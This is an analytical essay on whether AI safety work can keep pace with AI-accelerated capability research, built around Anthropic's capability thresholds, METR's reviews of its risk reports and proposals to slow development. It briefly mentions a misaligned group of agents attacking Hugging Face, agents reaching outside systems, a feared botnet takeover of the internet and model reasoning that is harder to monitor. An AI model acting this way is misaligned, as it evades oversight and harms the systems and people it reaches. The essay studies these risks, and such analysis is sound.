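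Safety work is often harder to check because a broken safeguard may have no visible effect until someone exploits it. When a coding agent fails, the program usually doesn't run. But Anthropic disclosed in August that it had missed a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse, for eleven months. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon grows about eightfold in that time. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the discovery led Anthropic to retroactively raise its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low".

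OpenAI has said that the written reasoning of its newest models has become harder to monitor, which weakens one of the main ways to check what a model is trying to do.

The claim that safety work speeds up less is therefore plausible, especially for work on problems nobody has identified yet. METR's November trial, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, also supports this claim. But nobody has published a direct measurement of how much AI speeds up safety research overall, so the size of the difference is unknown.

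That difference matters a great deal for plans to have AI solve the problem, because the work that people still have to check soon becomes the main limit. Suppose people would need 20 years to make very capable systems safe, and AI can do 70% of the work ten times as fast. The other 30% takes as long as before, so the total is 7.4 years. Making the AI a hundred times as fast as people would reduce this only to 6.1 years, but raising the share it can do to 95% would reduce it to 2.9 years, even at the lower speed.

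### More people

Companies can also assign more people to safety. By OpenAI's count, its documented safety and alignment workweeks rose by 77% between January and September 2026. If that rate continued, the total would double about every ten months. Better record-keeping could explain part of the rise, and workweeks don't measure what the work achieved.

The formula that Tadepalli used, with labour raised to the power 0.55 and research compute fixed, gives a rough idea of what the extra effort might achieve:

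$$1.77^{0.55} = 1.37$$

With the assumed 1.3-fold help from AI, safety work would be about 1.8 times as fast, and the backlog would grow by 1.4 months a year instead of 7.2. This example combines OpenAI's staffing with Anthropic's pace and uses a formula meant for capability research, so it isn't a forecast for either company. But it shows that the gap needn't widen much even if AI helps capability work more than safety work. Without help from AI, staff would have to grow 3.2-fold to make safety work 1.9 times as fast.

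Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. Most of the first group came from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. These transfers may help safety work catch up, both by adding people to it and by taking them away from capability work. But someone who is excellent at making training faster may need months to become useful in a new field.

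### How thresholds trigger safeguards

To avoid deciding case by case, AI companies have written frameworks that link safeguards to capability thresholds. Each company describes a dangerous capability, tests for it, and states which protections should be in place once a model has it. The company can then postpone expensive protections until it needs them, but only if it notices that a model is approaching the threshold early enough to build them.

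Suppose a capability doubles every $T$ months, the company takes $d$ months to detect a change, and the safeguards take $b$ months to build. To have them ready at capability level $c$, it must start building when the true level reaches

$$c\times2^{-(d+b)/T}$$

If detection takes four months and building protections takes six, a company has to start ten months before models reach the threshold. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a company that wants protections ready for a time horizon of 1,000 hours has to start at about 146 hours, or 15% of the threshold. With a doubling time of seven months, it could wait until about 371 hours.

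Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that automates research and development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is progress at twice the baseline rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

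Anthropic distinguishes a doubling of the pace of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which might raise the pace much less. The company can also declare the threshold met if it expects a doubling but hasn't yet observed one. This rule is sensible because a benchmark trend changes only after the research behind the new models is done.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests that find more ways around its safeguards than bug-bounty participants do. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

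### Whether Anthropic's threshold triggered in time

METR, an outside evaluator, has twice reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Its first review, from May 2026, covered the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Besides objecting to the staff survey, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

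METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion mostly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, such as its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Using such evidence is reasonable for a model already in use, but a company can't rely on it before release. If the model had been dangerous, some of the evidence would have been harm that had already happened.

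By the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to ai.rud.is, and the company was less confident that the risk was low. It had also updated its threshold for automated research. Revising a threshold can be sensible, and the older risk argument did have a gap. But when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders need both versions to tell whether the new one is stricter or looser.

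The dates of the next steps come mostly from Zinner, who compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date of the models that METR later assessed |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report and puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Its prospectus warns that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
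| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 hasn't met the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

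If the July models had crossed the threshold, the decision came at least 118 days late, long enough for the time horizon to double. If they hadn't, Anthropic may have acted before the doubling, as the rule intends. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who wasn't giving METR's official view, thought after reading its assessment that the threshold had been crossed.

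The measurements can't establish whether progress has sped up by the threshold factor of 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. The interval around its separate estimate from benchmark scores includes 2 and is far too wide to give a clear warning.

The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic compares its current pace with both the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect now without such help. Against the second baseline, METR's figures give a speed-up of only about 1.6 times. For that to reach 2 times, with AI still causing 80% of the rise, the total speed-up would have to be about 2.7 times. Someone who uses only the historical baseline could therefore declare the threshold met much earlier.

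A decision based on expectations avoids some of the delay but is harder to check. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. According to METR, the redacted material includes forecasts for future models. Reviewers also work under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review, is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication but made no redactions.

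According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. In the filing five days later, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications of having met the threshold.

The framework did produce a decision, but that decision doesn't seem to have caused Anthropic's most visible precaution, which was delaying pretraining to protect its weights. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, fifteen days before it declared the threshold met. It needed the extra time because at least some of the protections it wanted weren't ready when it expected to start training. The delay may have prevented a gap in security, but it seems to have come from a separate judgement by management.

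### The campaign to slow development

If safety work can't speed up enough, companies can slow capability work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in early September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Days later, Amodei published his own proposal.

Amodei gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

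Amodei proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. This is a serious obstacle, because a company that slows down alone can lose its lead without slowing the frontier much.

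OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, ETV Bharat reports. That approach avoids holding back companies that are already careful, but it leaves companies to judge their own work and doesn't bind a competitor that chooses to go faster.

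In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also opposes stopping development, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He now wants laws that require risk assessments when training or internal use begins, as well as before release. Authorities could block training or use if a model's safeguards didn't match its capabilities. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. Existing state laws and civil liability would still apply alongside the federal rules, and states could be stricter in most areas.

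### What the pauses bought

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 after incidents in which their agents reached outside systems. Anthropic also held back Mythos, a finished model, from February to June. That probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. At METR's latest rate, models' time horizon more than doubles during a four-month delay like this one. Anthropic is also delaying the general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve.

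Delaying a release gives the company time to improve protections against misuse by customers. It does less to reduce risks inside the company, where staff may already be using the model to build its successor. Delaying pretraining addresses those risks earlier, because the more capable model doesn't yet exist for anyone to steal or misuse.

Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced in November, was to last at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. During the delay, Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. This is a concrete gain in security, but the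 company hasn't published a measure of how much safer its next model will be.

Anthropic may recover some of the lost time because it continued small-scale research, and the January run can use any better methods that come out of it. The model may then arrive six weeks late but be more capable than the one Anthropic would have started training in November. A delay slows progress by its full length only if the other work that feeds into the model also stops.

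How much a six-week delay helps depends on how much time is left. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher and OpenAI board member, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Six weeks is almost a quarter of that time. But the consensus even among people worried about such risks is that they are more likely a few years away. If dangerous systems are three years away, six weeks adds only 4% to the time to prepare. To gain the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, the industry would need almost nine such delays.

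### Waiting before building the next model

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use it for security and safety work once they have confirmed that internal use is safe. Fourteen days is long enough for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations but leaves little time to fix any problems it reveals.

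A wait between models would also slow recursive self-improvement. In the earlier example, each round of improvement is 1.2 times as large as the last and takes three months. If the wait adds its full length to each round, the results are as follows.

| Wait per round | Rounds a year | Growth in the size of improvements over a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.07 times |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 1.88 times |
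| 60 days | 2.4 | 1.55 times |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 1.44 times |

The 14-day wait makes little difference in this example, while the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law roughly halves the yearly increase. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A wait also can't stop a self-sustaining loop. Each round of improvement is still 1.2 times as large as the last, so improvements keep growing, but more slowly. The wait mainly gives people time to study each model before it influences the next one.

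The rule depends heavily on where the company draws the line between safety and capability research. Better monitoring of an agent, for example, could also help researchers find out why it fails and make it more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides this for itself, and that outsiders can't verify the original or the new date for pretraining. The criticism is fair, though Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, reasoning that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check both the dates and how a new model is used, if they may publish what they find.

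### How much time safety work needs

Others think the planned slowdown is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. He calls the companies' plans for such a speed-up nebulous.

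The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks is needed, so he thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

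Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of building powerful AI responsibly to push competitors to adopt better practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that this strategy also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence. He thinks that if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, persuading others to copy them isn't worth a faster race. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects.

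Amodei and Lifland agree that progress should slow, but disagree mainly about how much safety work remains and whether a pause is feasible. Waiting periods and a domestic slowdown could provide much of the time needed if a year or two of extra work would be enough, but if the work needs a decade, these measures would delay the danger without giving researchers enough time to remove it. Ten successful fixes and a 77% increase in workweeks show that safety work can grow quickly, but neither figure measures how much work remains.
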